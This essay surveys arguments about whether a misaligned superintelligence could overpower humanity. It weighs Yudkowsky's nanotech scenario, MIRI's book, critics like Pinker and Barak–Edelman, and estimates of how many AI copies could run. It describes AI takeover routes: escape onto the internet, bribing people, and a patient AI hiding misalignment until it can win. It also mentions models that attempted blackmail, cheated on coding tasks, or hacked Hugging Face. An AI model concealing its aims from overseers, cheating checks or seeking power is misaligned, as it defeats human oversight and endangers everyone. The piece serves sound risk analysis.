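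In Yudkowsky's example, the system gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to firms that turn them into proteins. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is behind the request to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds more advanced machinery, which then builds "diamondoid bacteria". These are microscopic machines that run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements in air, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at a set time. Yudkowsky presents this plan as a lower bound, since a real superintelligence would do at least as well as any plan he could think of, but it is a lower bound only if it would work.

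titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, tested the example against the relevant research. The writer, a computational physicist who uses a pseudonym, found that Yudkowsky had apparently invented the phrase himself. The nearest real field is diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which tries to assemble diamond-like structures by pushing atoms into place with a mechanical tool. In the early 2000s, a small group of researchers drew up a plan that would have led to commercial nanofactories by 2030.

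In one of the group's designs, a tool deposits a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale a tool cannot simply let go. titotal compares it to a bricklayer who has to glue his hand to each brick, glue the brick to the wall, and then rip his hand away. According to the group's calculations, the atoms attach readily to the surface, releasing about 3 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single atoms). Pulling the tool away takes about 5 electronvolts, and the atoms end up in a lower-energy state if they come away with the tool than if they stay on the surface. In the group's simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tip always succeeded in a more advanced simulation, but titotal finds this hard to believe.

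The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the relevant surface, so an experimenter could hardly tell whether the atoms had stayed in place. titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all.

AI could speed up the research, but titotal doubts that it would do so spectacularly. A program learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but high-quality simulations in quantum chemistry can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and they rely on approximations because nobody can solve the exact equations. Somebody also has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. He thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an AI that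 tried to build such machines.

He limits this forecast to roughly the next decade and assumes no intelligence explosion. Critics in the comments objected that these limits exclude the system Yudkowsky was worried about. One pointed out that a few weeks per simulation is not long for a patient AI. Another argued that if people can ever develop such technology, human-level systems can too, perhaps much faster.

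That last reply would turn the best-known example of the ability argument into a scale argument. If people could build a nanofactory in 60 years, the AI would only do it sooner. People can also order proteins and bribe a stranger. The step that might require an ability people lack is designing proteins that work in a beaker with little or no prior experiment. titotal's point about approximations is a good reason to doubt that any mind could do this by calculation alone, though it doesn't prove that none could.

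Several commenters thought the details hardly mattered, because highly engineered bacteria could do the same job. Another commenter objected to this change of method with an analogy. Alice says repeatedly that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, and when an expert shows that the boilers are fine, she says it will hit a sandbar instead. She may still be right, but her listeners should trust the prediction a little less. Her defenders replied that Alice was really predicting sabotage, and that blowing up the boilers was only one way to do it.

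Ruling out one method, such as nanotechnology, weakens the argument less if there are many others. Suppose, with made-up figures, that ten independent methods each have a 20% chance of being feasible. The chance that at least one is feasible is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and ruling out one method lowers it only to 87%. With just two methods, ruling out one lowers the chance from 36% to 20%. However, the methods are probably not independent. If nanotechnology fails because experiments are slow and hard to hide, the same problem would hinder an AI trying to design new bacteria.

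### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares put their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. According to S.K., a forum writer who defends much of the book, chapters 4 and 5 argue that developers cannot reliably choose or predict an AI's aims, chapter 6 argues that such an AI would defeat humanity, and chapters 7 to 9 show how this might happen through a story about a fictional AI named Sable.

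Outside the story, Yudkowsky and Soares name three things that an AI might do once it was strong enough: escape onto the internet, improve itself and invent new kinds of biotechnology. Human hackers and dishonest employees already steal software, so an escape could use known methods. Human researchers improve AI systems every day, and many copies of an AI could do the same work faster. Only the new biotechnology might require abilities that humans lack, and that depends on what the AI invents. If it designed a virus that a good laboratory could design in ten years, it would only have been faster than humans.

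Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, relies even less on superhuman ability when he defends the book. He was replying to Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The blogger multiplied five estimates:

- a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents;
- a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them;
- a 30% chance that better methods fail too;
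- a 40% chance that people do not shut the systems down after a near miss;
- an 80% chance that the systems are able to kill or disempower everyone.

Only the last figure concerns the AI's power, and it is high for an optimist. The blogger gave the AI a 20% chance of failing because it might need experiments that it could not run in secret, or there might be no cheap technology that kills everyone. He also noted that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world, especially as a mind without a body.

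Harms agrees that humans needed more than intelligence to conquer the Earth or build the atomic bomb. They also needed ambition, teamwork, capital and labour, and he expects AI systems to have all of these. As software, AI systems could copy themselves almost instantly and operate machines anywhere. If they could not make exotic weapons such as nanotechnology, "they could just use robots with guns".

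This is a good reply to the claim that AI could not win, but it depends on scale. A robot army would need a great many machines, as well as factories and fuel, and people would notice the preparations.

### Whether anything could prove the argument wrong

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by noting that their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. They argue that a theory of how training shapes an AI's aims should yield testable predictions about existing systems, though they don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce a hostile superintelligence.

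The book's online appendix does list evidence from existing systems, such as a model that tried blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, whereas the book predicts alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a chatbot's friendliness proves little, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker's homemade cookies could be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

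Most of this concerns the aims premise, which both versions of the argument share. The ability argument has a similar weakness. A critic who refutes one particular method does little to undermine the prediction that AI will win by a method nobody can foresee, as the dispute over nanotechnology showed.

One defender, commenting below the essay, replies that a logical argument can be sound before there is any data, and that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. S.K. adds that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by trying. That explains why nobody has seen an attempt, but it also means that the good behaviour of today's systems fits S.K.'s view and that of Barnett and colleagues equally well.

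A third commenter thinks it doesn't matter whether an AI's drives are alien, because if one human being became superintelligent, ordinary selfishness would be enough to risk disaster. This seems right, so the ability argument doesn't need to assume that AI minds are alien, as long as their aims conflict with people's.

The claim about ability is easier to test than the claim about aims. If more skilled systems find openings that defenders miss, today's systems should already do so in narrow fields, and do so more often as they improve. Gulf News reported that OpenAI technology operating outside human supervision had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. However, the system may have used methods that skilled human hackers already have.

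### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares think the main difficulty is that engineers can safely test their ideas only on an AI too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. Those ideas then have to work the first time on a more powerful AI, because it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, yet it could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar intermediate stage, during which people will be able to find and correct faults. OpenAI's language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. In their own reviews, Clara Collier and the philosopher Will MacAskill also criticised the book's reliance on a sudden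 jump in ability.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to enslaved dragons to argue that slow growth would not make AIs safe. However slowly the dragons grow up, once mature they "will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer.

The reasoning does not depend on fantastical abilities. Suppose an AI's ability grows smoothly for years. As long as it would certainly lose a fight, a misaligned system with some foresight gains nothing by misbehaving, so it behaves just as an aligned one would. When its chances become good enough, it acts. Its behaviour changes suddenly even though its ability grew smoothly, and until then engineers will have fixed only the faults it let them see. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* makes the related argument that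 a system that does not age could prefer a restrained, covert approach over very long periods.

So the ability argument works without a sudden jump only if misaligned systems are patient and good at hiding. Some might not be. A system that overestimated its chances would attack too early and give people a warning. Bentham's Bulldog expected such near misses and thought it 60% likely that people would respond by shutting the systems down.

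Harms thinks that figure is much too high. The AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance, all five would happen only about a third of the time. But Harms's list is open to the same objection he makes to Bentham's Bulldog, that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough uncertain steps. MIRI researchers call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

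Gulf News reported that OpenAI halted the training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, then resumed it under tighter controls. This looks like the gradual correction that Barnett and colleagues expect, and falls far short of the worldwide ban that Bentham's Bulldog had in mind. The halt shows that companies will pause in response to a warning, but not whether tighter controls would expose a system that was waiting for a better chance.

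### How few systems would be enough

If the ability argument is right, a very small number of AI systems would be enough to cause a catastrophe. A single system that could outplan every government would not need millions of copies, so a shortage of chips or electricity would not protect people. Ordinary defences would hardly help either, because people mostly prepare for attacks they can imagine. Even alert and well-funded overseers could do everything they knew how to do and still fail to prevent a catastrophe, so the argument does not depend on people being careless.

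But the argument has to assume a lot about the world. There must be a way for a small actor with few resources to gain control, without years of experiments or any experiments that people would notice. There must also be no other AI system of similar ability that is willing and able to defend people.

Even some defenders of this argument doubt that one superior mind is enough. S.K. thinks that a single superintelligent human could not kill everyone and rebuild civilisation, and that several would have to form a collective, share what they knew and agree on their aims. S.K. expects AI systems to be superhuman at this kind of cooperation too. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on the number of systems as well as their abilities.

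Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer and how much easier dangerous technologies would become to create. He thinks many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. If a system could design a cheap weapon that nobody could foresee or block, a small group of people might use it even if the system had no aims of its own. This argument doesn't require a misaligned AI, but it still assumes that such a weapon is possible and that someone could build it without years of visible experiments.

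## How much power greater intelligence brings

The ability argument assumes that a mind far more intelligent than people would also be far more powerful. Hardly anyone denies that intelligence helps people get what they want, but people disagree about how much a further increase would help, and at which tasks. For example, a cheap weapon that nobody could foresee would give its designer great power, but a very intelligent system might still be unable to design one.

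### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) argues that predictions of AI doom misunderstand intelligence. He says they treat it as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an omniscient machine. In his view, every intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

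Alexander answers that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent still, and the series to overtake people at some point. He also thinks the word refers to something real. Psychologists who test rats, primates and birds find that animals that do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. AI models follow the same pattern. Alexander cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests as different as grammar, trivia and software engineering.

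He compares Pinker's objection to a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues pretended to prove that no machine could be larger than a person. Size is not one quantity either, since a snake is long but thin, yet a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

The two men had argued about this before. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson (2022) recalls that Pinker and his allies were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander predicted that later models would stop making such blunders, and they did. Pinker seems to accept part of this. According to *哈佛大学心理学家* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

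That record is a good reason not to assume progress will stop just below the human level. It's weaker evidence that intelligence is a single ability, because models with higher scores are usually also larger and trained on more text, which gives them more practice at everything at once. All the tests behind the 80% figure also have answers that somebody can mark, and nobody has a comparable test of how well a system can outmanoeuvre a government.

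*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), an essay on an independent blog, criticises people who extrapolate AI progress along a straight line, for example by calling GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a clever high-school student. This makes sense only if equal steps on such a scale are equal amounts of intelligence, which nobody has shown. The essay is right about forecasts that rely on the size of the steps, but the ability argument needs only a ranking. If a system is better than every human at hacking and weapons research, the argument doesn't depend on how much better it is, or on whether that can be measured.

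The flaw in the comparison with size that matters more here is that a bigger animal isn't always more powerful. Blue whales are bigger than people by any measure, and whalers still hunted them almost to extinction. Alexander's argument gives good grounds for expecting AI to become more intelligent than people, but it doesn't show what that would enable AI to do.

### What thinking cannot replace

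Nothing Alexander says about test scores refutes Pinker's point about observation and experiment, because a system could get the highest score on every test and still not know facts that nobody has measured.

Greater intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed to answer a question, but only up to a point. Suppose exactly one of a million possible explanations of a disease is right, and a scientist can run tests that answer yes or no without error. If she tests the explanations one at a time, she may need almost a million tests. If she can design each test so that half of the remaining explanations predict yes and half predict no, she needs only 20, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. In general, no scientist, however intelligent, can guarantee finding the right explanation out of N with fewer than log₂ N such tests.

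Intelligence has therefore saved her nearly a million experiments, an enormous advantage, but she still has to run the last 20. If each takes a year and depends on the result of the one before, she will need 20 years. She might be able to design all 20 in advance and run them at the same time, but that would still take a year.

She might also find that someone has already done some of the tests. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, while another set reported that fish oil had the opposite effects. He suggested fish oil as a treatment without running an experiment. An AI system that had read every published paper might make many such connections. But doctors still had to give fish oil to patients to find out whether Swanson was right.

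Greater intelligence will bring a large advantage in fields where the records already contain the answer or where tests are fast and cheap. The advantage will be smaller where the crucial fact takes months to observe, such as how a new virus behaves in the human body.

### The charge that superintelligence can "do anything"

Dean Ball (2026), in *2023*, complains that people worried about AI safety are too willing to gloss over the details when they describe what a superintelligence could do. Ball, a policy writer formerly at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, describes their reasoning as a tautology, in which a superintelligence could do some frightening thing because it is a superintelligence. He expects AI to match and probably exceed most earlier general-purpose technologies in importance, but he rejects the idea that one AI system could, merely by existing, transform the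 world so quickly that people would have no influence over the result.

The reasoning he describes is valid for some tasks. If people fail to do something only because nobody is clever enough, a sufficiently clever system can do it. But some obstacles can't be overcome by any amount of intelligence. Suppose a spy intercepts a message encrypted with a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and never used again. Every message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so even a superintelligence could not work out from that text alone which one the sender wrote.

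Defenders of the ability argument would say that a superintelligence would get around the cipher rather than attack it, perhaps by bribing a clerk or reading the message on the sender's screen before encryption. This is a fair reply, and human spies have long worked this way. But it replaces the claim that a superintelligence can do anything with a claim about particular clerks and screens, which the sender can check and do something about.

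Bostrom avoids the tautology by naming six skills and asking what each would allow a system to do. Ball's charge is more damaging to the argument's claim that there is at least one route to control, because a list of skills doesn't establish that claim, however far each skill exceeds the human level.

### Chaos and long-range plans

A system that wanted to take over the world would presumably need a plan. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) doubt that superhuman intelligence would help much with long plans. They distinguish short-term goals, such as winning a chess game or writing a program that meets a specification, from long-term goals, such as choosing a strategy to maximise a company's value over ten years. A customer can judge a finished program on its merits, but nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until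 the company has tried it.

A misaligned AI would face people who are more capable than they are today, because they would have AI of their own to write software, secure networks and look for threats. Barak and Edelman therefore think that people will lose control only if, in several key domains, AI with long-term goals is far more useful than AI without them. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage.

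Their main reason is that prediction becomes harder with distance until everyone does equally badly. An elaborate weather model beats a simple one over days or weeks, and then its advantage disappears. Barak and Edelman don't claim that society is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense, only that small differences can have large effects later. If a forecaster's error doubles every two weeks, starting with an error k times smaller lets her see further ahead by

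2 × log₂ k weeks.

A thousandfold improvement gains her about 20 weeks. Improving a thousandfold again gains only another 20.

Barak and Edelman also cite the army test scores of Swedish men. Those who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored only about 0.85 above average, though they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, such leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

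The same figures also give some evidence that greater intelligence brings more power, because the men who led larger firms tended to have higher scores. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees had scored about 0.4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, those of firms with 25 to 249 about 0.6, and those of the largest firms 0.85. These scores all fall within the human range, so they can't show what a mind far outside it would do.

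A more serious problem is that gaining power may not require long-range prediction. A sailor who can't forecast the wind a month ahead can still cross an ocean by adjusting the sails every few minutes. Money, allies and spare copies are useful in almost any future, so a system could collect them without knowing what it would need them for. And if it could finish its preparations in five weeks, it would not need to predict the chaotic decade that followed. One reader commented below the essay that an AI needs to find only one plan that gives it a significant advantage, while Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all such plans.

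Part of their case is also out of date. They argued that training by trial and error works badly on long tasks. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a system will complete 10 steps 60% of the time but 100 steps only 0.6% of the time, so it will rarely reach the reward it is meant to learn from. Companies have since found ways to train language models on tasks with many steps, though these tasks are still much shorter than running a company for ten years. Alexander counts agency and long time horizons among the skills that have improved from one generation of models to the next.

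### Tools, capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people owe their power more to their tools than to their brains. Ball takes "normal" to mean that AI will follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread in wild and surprising ways but under some human influence.

Barak and Edelman note that since the scientific revolution, the world economy has grown about 10,000-fold and the distances people can measure in space have grown a trillionfold, although human brains have not improved in that time. They suggest that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and could build on more of other people's work.

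If this is right, it matters to the ability argument in two ways. First, AI tools make people more powerful too, so a hostile system has to overtake people whose own power is growing. Second, a system's capability is different from its power. A system that could run an electrical grid has no power over it until somebody connects the two, and people can refuse to connect them or insist on a switch that disconnects them again.

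The obvious reply is that people will not refuse. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write, as an example of the predictions Pinker rejects. In the scenario, an AI spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then releases a dozen biological weapons and uses drones to kill the survivors. Before the attack, it has provided cures for most diseases and ended poverty. By then it also controls a large industrial economy, which would make even an AI of human intelligence very dangerous.

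People might also lose control of access without deciding to grant it, because a good hacker can turn capability directly into power by taking over other people's machines. The distinction between capability and power therefore does not guarantee safety, but it does suggest where people should put their defences. Pinker seems to agree. IT之家 reports that the dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and that he wants independent oversight, accountability and human control.

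### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people already perform many tasks about as well as anyone could, because chance causes most of the remaining errors. For example, they made the testable prediction that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They made the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

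The mathematics of forecasting shows what they have in mind. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says f, her average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 30% and gets an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A good human forecaster who says 35% averages 0.2125. The perfect forecaster does only slightly better because nearly all of the human's score comes from the randomness of the event.

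But the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster knows. A system that had read every local newspaper in a country might have good reason to put the chance of a coup at 90% when everyone else put it at 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works only if such evidence is rare, or if trained people find most of it anyway.

Testing the prediction requires a comparison with people, because getting 85% of questions right means little unless we know how hard the questions were. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), on Alexander's blog, describes how the forecasting website Metaculus compares AI systems on a common scale with two human benchmarks, the combined forecasts of everyone on the site and the forecasts of its top professionals. The professionals, preferably working as a team, are the right comparison for this prediction.

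The post's title could be true without refuting the prediction. A superforecaster is a person whose forecasts are reliably among the best, so an AI superforecaster would match trained people, but the prediction fails only if AI clearly outperforms them. A high place in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, would not refute it either, because most entrants are not professionals, the questions cover more than geopolitics, and one season has few enough questions for luck to matter. AI would refute the prediction if it beat a team of professionals on geopolitical questions repeatedly over several seasons.

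The evidence on persuasion is more damaging. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with debate champions and professional canvassers. AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations of real money. Both groups were trained, and the difference in fundraising is large enough to matter.

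It is doubtful that the donors acted against their own self-interest. They lost money, but people often give to charity willingly and are glad afterwards. Persuading someone to give away their savings or betray their employer would be a much clearer case. So the study refutes the general claim that people are already close to the limit of persuasion, but it doesn't quite meet the terms of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

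Those terms may be too narrow for the question of catastrophe. A con artist rarely asks victims to act against what they see as their interests, because he can change what they believe. In Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example, the stranger who mixes the proteins takes a bribe or believes a false story, and thinks it's a good deal. Barak and Edelman give another reason to be sceptical about manipulation, which is that greater intelligence is little help in talking a dog out of a bone. But unlike people, dogs don't understand arguments or want money.

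A threefold advantage in persuasion also doesn't tell us how likely an AI is to persuade one stubborn person. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a human con artist succeeds with 2% of people and an AI with 6%. The AI would still fail 94% of the time against any particular security guard. If it could approach 50 guards, it would have about a 95% chance of persuading at least one, compared with 64% for the human. Much of the danger would come from the number of attempts, which would also help a persuader of ordinary skill.

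### Open problems in mathematics

The clearest cases of AI doing what people had failed to do come from mathematics, though the successes should be weighed against the number of attempts. In the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, AI solved 2 of 68 open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

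Alexander's letter mentions that an internal OpenAI model "recently solved Navier-Stokes", the equations that describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's own claim was narrower. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the company announced in September that its agents had resolved a forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on how related fluid equations can break down under a smooth outside force. In November, the newspaper still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems to have been solved.

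The best-verified result is also the most famous. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of a file, but not that the statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, so reviewers had to check both the proof and the statement.

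They did so within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement by the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which develops Lean's main library of mathematics. The two groups certified both the theorem's statement and its proof after running several independent checkers, some of which have been proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised version, on which many more results depend.

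The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president said the rules date from before AI. They require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years (International Business Times, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), so the delay is little evidence of whether the proof is correct.

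### Beyond human reach, or only unreached

Until November 2026, every mathematician who tried to prove the Riemann Hypothesis had failed. Their failure doesn't show that a proof was beyond human reach. Although people had more than 160 years to find one, many experts spent little time on the problem because they saw no clear way to begin.

How Alpöge and Claude divided the work also suggests that people were not hopelessly far from a proof. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge started from a result that Sergei Stepanov proved in 1969, which resembles the Riemann Hypothesis but concerns an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's method uses calculus in a way that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced that step with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how many were needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps, and writes that near the end it "far outpaced"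 him. On this account, a human chose the direction and AI did the hardest technical work, much as Barak and Edelman would expect. International Business Times adds that a rival human proof was claimed on the same day, which, if correct, would show that the hypothesis was within human reach.

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof, and Alpöge admitted that his own description of Claude's contribution "might make zero sense". But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has already used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Someone who read one line a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 140 years for the original and about 32 weeks for the short version. Reading every line is not the same as understanding the whole, but most of the original's length was evidently unnecessary. Barak and Edelman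 point out that undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover, with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks.

So nobody had reached the result before, but there's no good evidence yet that nobody could have. The evidence does support the weaker claim that a good mathematician working with Claude was superhuman at this task compared with an organisation on a deadline. Alpöge and Claude apparently needed months for something that no university department could have promised to deliver within a year, or even within ten.

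### From proofs to laboratories

Whether an AI that is good at mathematics could also design a weapon depends on how similar the tasks are. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a system can make millions of attempts without buying equipment, a proof checker can reject the bad ones quickly and almost without error, and no opponent changes the problem in the meantime.

| Task | How a system finds out whether an attempt worked | Typical wait |
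|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | It runs a proof checker | Seconds to hours |
| Breaking into software | It attacks its own copy of the program | Seconds to days |
| Designing a drug or a virus | Someone makes it and tests it on cells, animals or people | Weeks to years |
| Winning control of a country | It waits to see how people respond | Months to decades |

The waiting times are rough estimates, but they differ by so much that the imprecision doesn't matter. Of the skills that could bring power, hacking is the most like mathematics, because a system can practise in private and learn at once whether an attack works. The results in mathematics are therefore good reason to expect AI to find software flaws that human experts have missed for years. The resemblance is weaker if the attacker has no copy of the target's software, or if the defenders are using AI to look for the same flaws.

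Biology is much less similar. Better mathematics would help scientists analyse data and choose experiments, and it might improve the approximations used in chemistry simulations. But the designer of the weapons in *AI 2027* would have to know that the weapons could spread silently through almost the whole population, and that a chemical spray would then trigger them. Someone would have to test the weapons on living things and wait for the results, because a proof checker can't establish either fact.

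## The argument from large numbers of human-level systems

An AI system that could not design a new weapon without years of experiments might still be dangerous if enough copies of it were running. Karnofsky makes this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He summarises Bostrom's argument about superpowers but sets it aside because he thinks people would be in trouble even if AI systems had roughly human abilities. He asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about them should also worry about an equally large population of AI systems.

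His argument has five steps:

1. Training a human-level system takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it for a year.
2. Whoever trains the first such system can therefore use the same amount of computing to run a huge number of copies.
3. The copies earn money, acquire more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip, so their number grows.
4. They get hold of servers and property that people cannot shut down.
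5. Working together, they build up enough military strength to defeat everyone else.

Karnofsky assumes, rather than argues, in this essay that AI systems would want to do this. He also assumes that they would cooperate with each other, and asks whether they would win.

### How many copies there would be

The first two steps rest on a simple formula. Let C be the computing needed to train the system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and let r be the FLOP per second that one copy needs to run. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so

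copies running for a year = C / (r × 31,500,000).

In a footnote, Karnofsky explains that he adapted his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumes that a human-level system arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computing used for training could then run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. He says the report's central estimates would give a higher number, though at a later date.

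The result is much smaller with the computing that companies have actually used. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run, as of September 2025, was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither Karnofsky nor Epoch made the calculations in the last two rows of this table, which simply put Epoch's figure into the formula:

| Training (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for a year |
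|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky's assumption) | 10¹⁴ | about 300 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Epoch's estimate) | 10¹⁴ | about 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Epoch's estimate) | 10¹³ | about 1.6 million |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 2,000, entirely because of their training figures. Karnofsky was guessing about a machine in 2036, while Epoch was estimating the size of a real training run. To close the gap by 2036, the largest training runs would have to double every year. The third row's lower figure for running compute is realistic for today's language models, which do about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens a second needs 10¹³ FLOP per second.

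Copies also work longer hours. One copy can run for all 8,760 hours in a year, whereas a full-time employee works about 2,000, so 160,000 copies would work as many hours as about 700,000 employees. But the first human-level systems might be slow. A commenter on the forum post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* suggests that computers could be stuck for decades at human intelligence and a fiftieth of human speed. In that case, 160,000 copies would do only as much thinking as 3,200 people who never slept.

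The estimated number of copies is so high because AI systems need much more experience than people do. Training a language model takes about three times as much computing per token as running it, so the computing used to train a model could generate about three times as much text as the model read. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of Karnofsky's essay gives a similar rule of thumb. If a system could learn its job from 30 years of experience, as a person does, the computing used to train it could run only about 90 copies for a year. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies requires a system trained on the equivalent of about 100 million years of experience.

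If a discovery let AI learn as efficiently as people, training would take little compute, and the formula would therefore predict a tiny population. The actual population could still be large, because companies could fill their existing computers with copies of the system. The formula works best as a rough guide to the starting population of systems that learn the way current ones do.

### A country of geniuses

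Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a number between these estimates. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he expects that the computers used to train a powerful AI system could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and compares it to 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thinks a national security adviser would have to treat them as perhaps the most serious threat ever, and that this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

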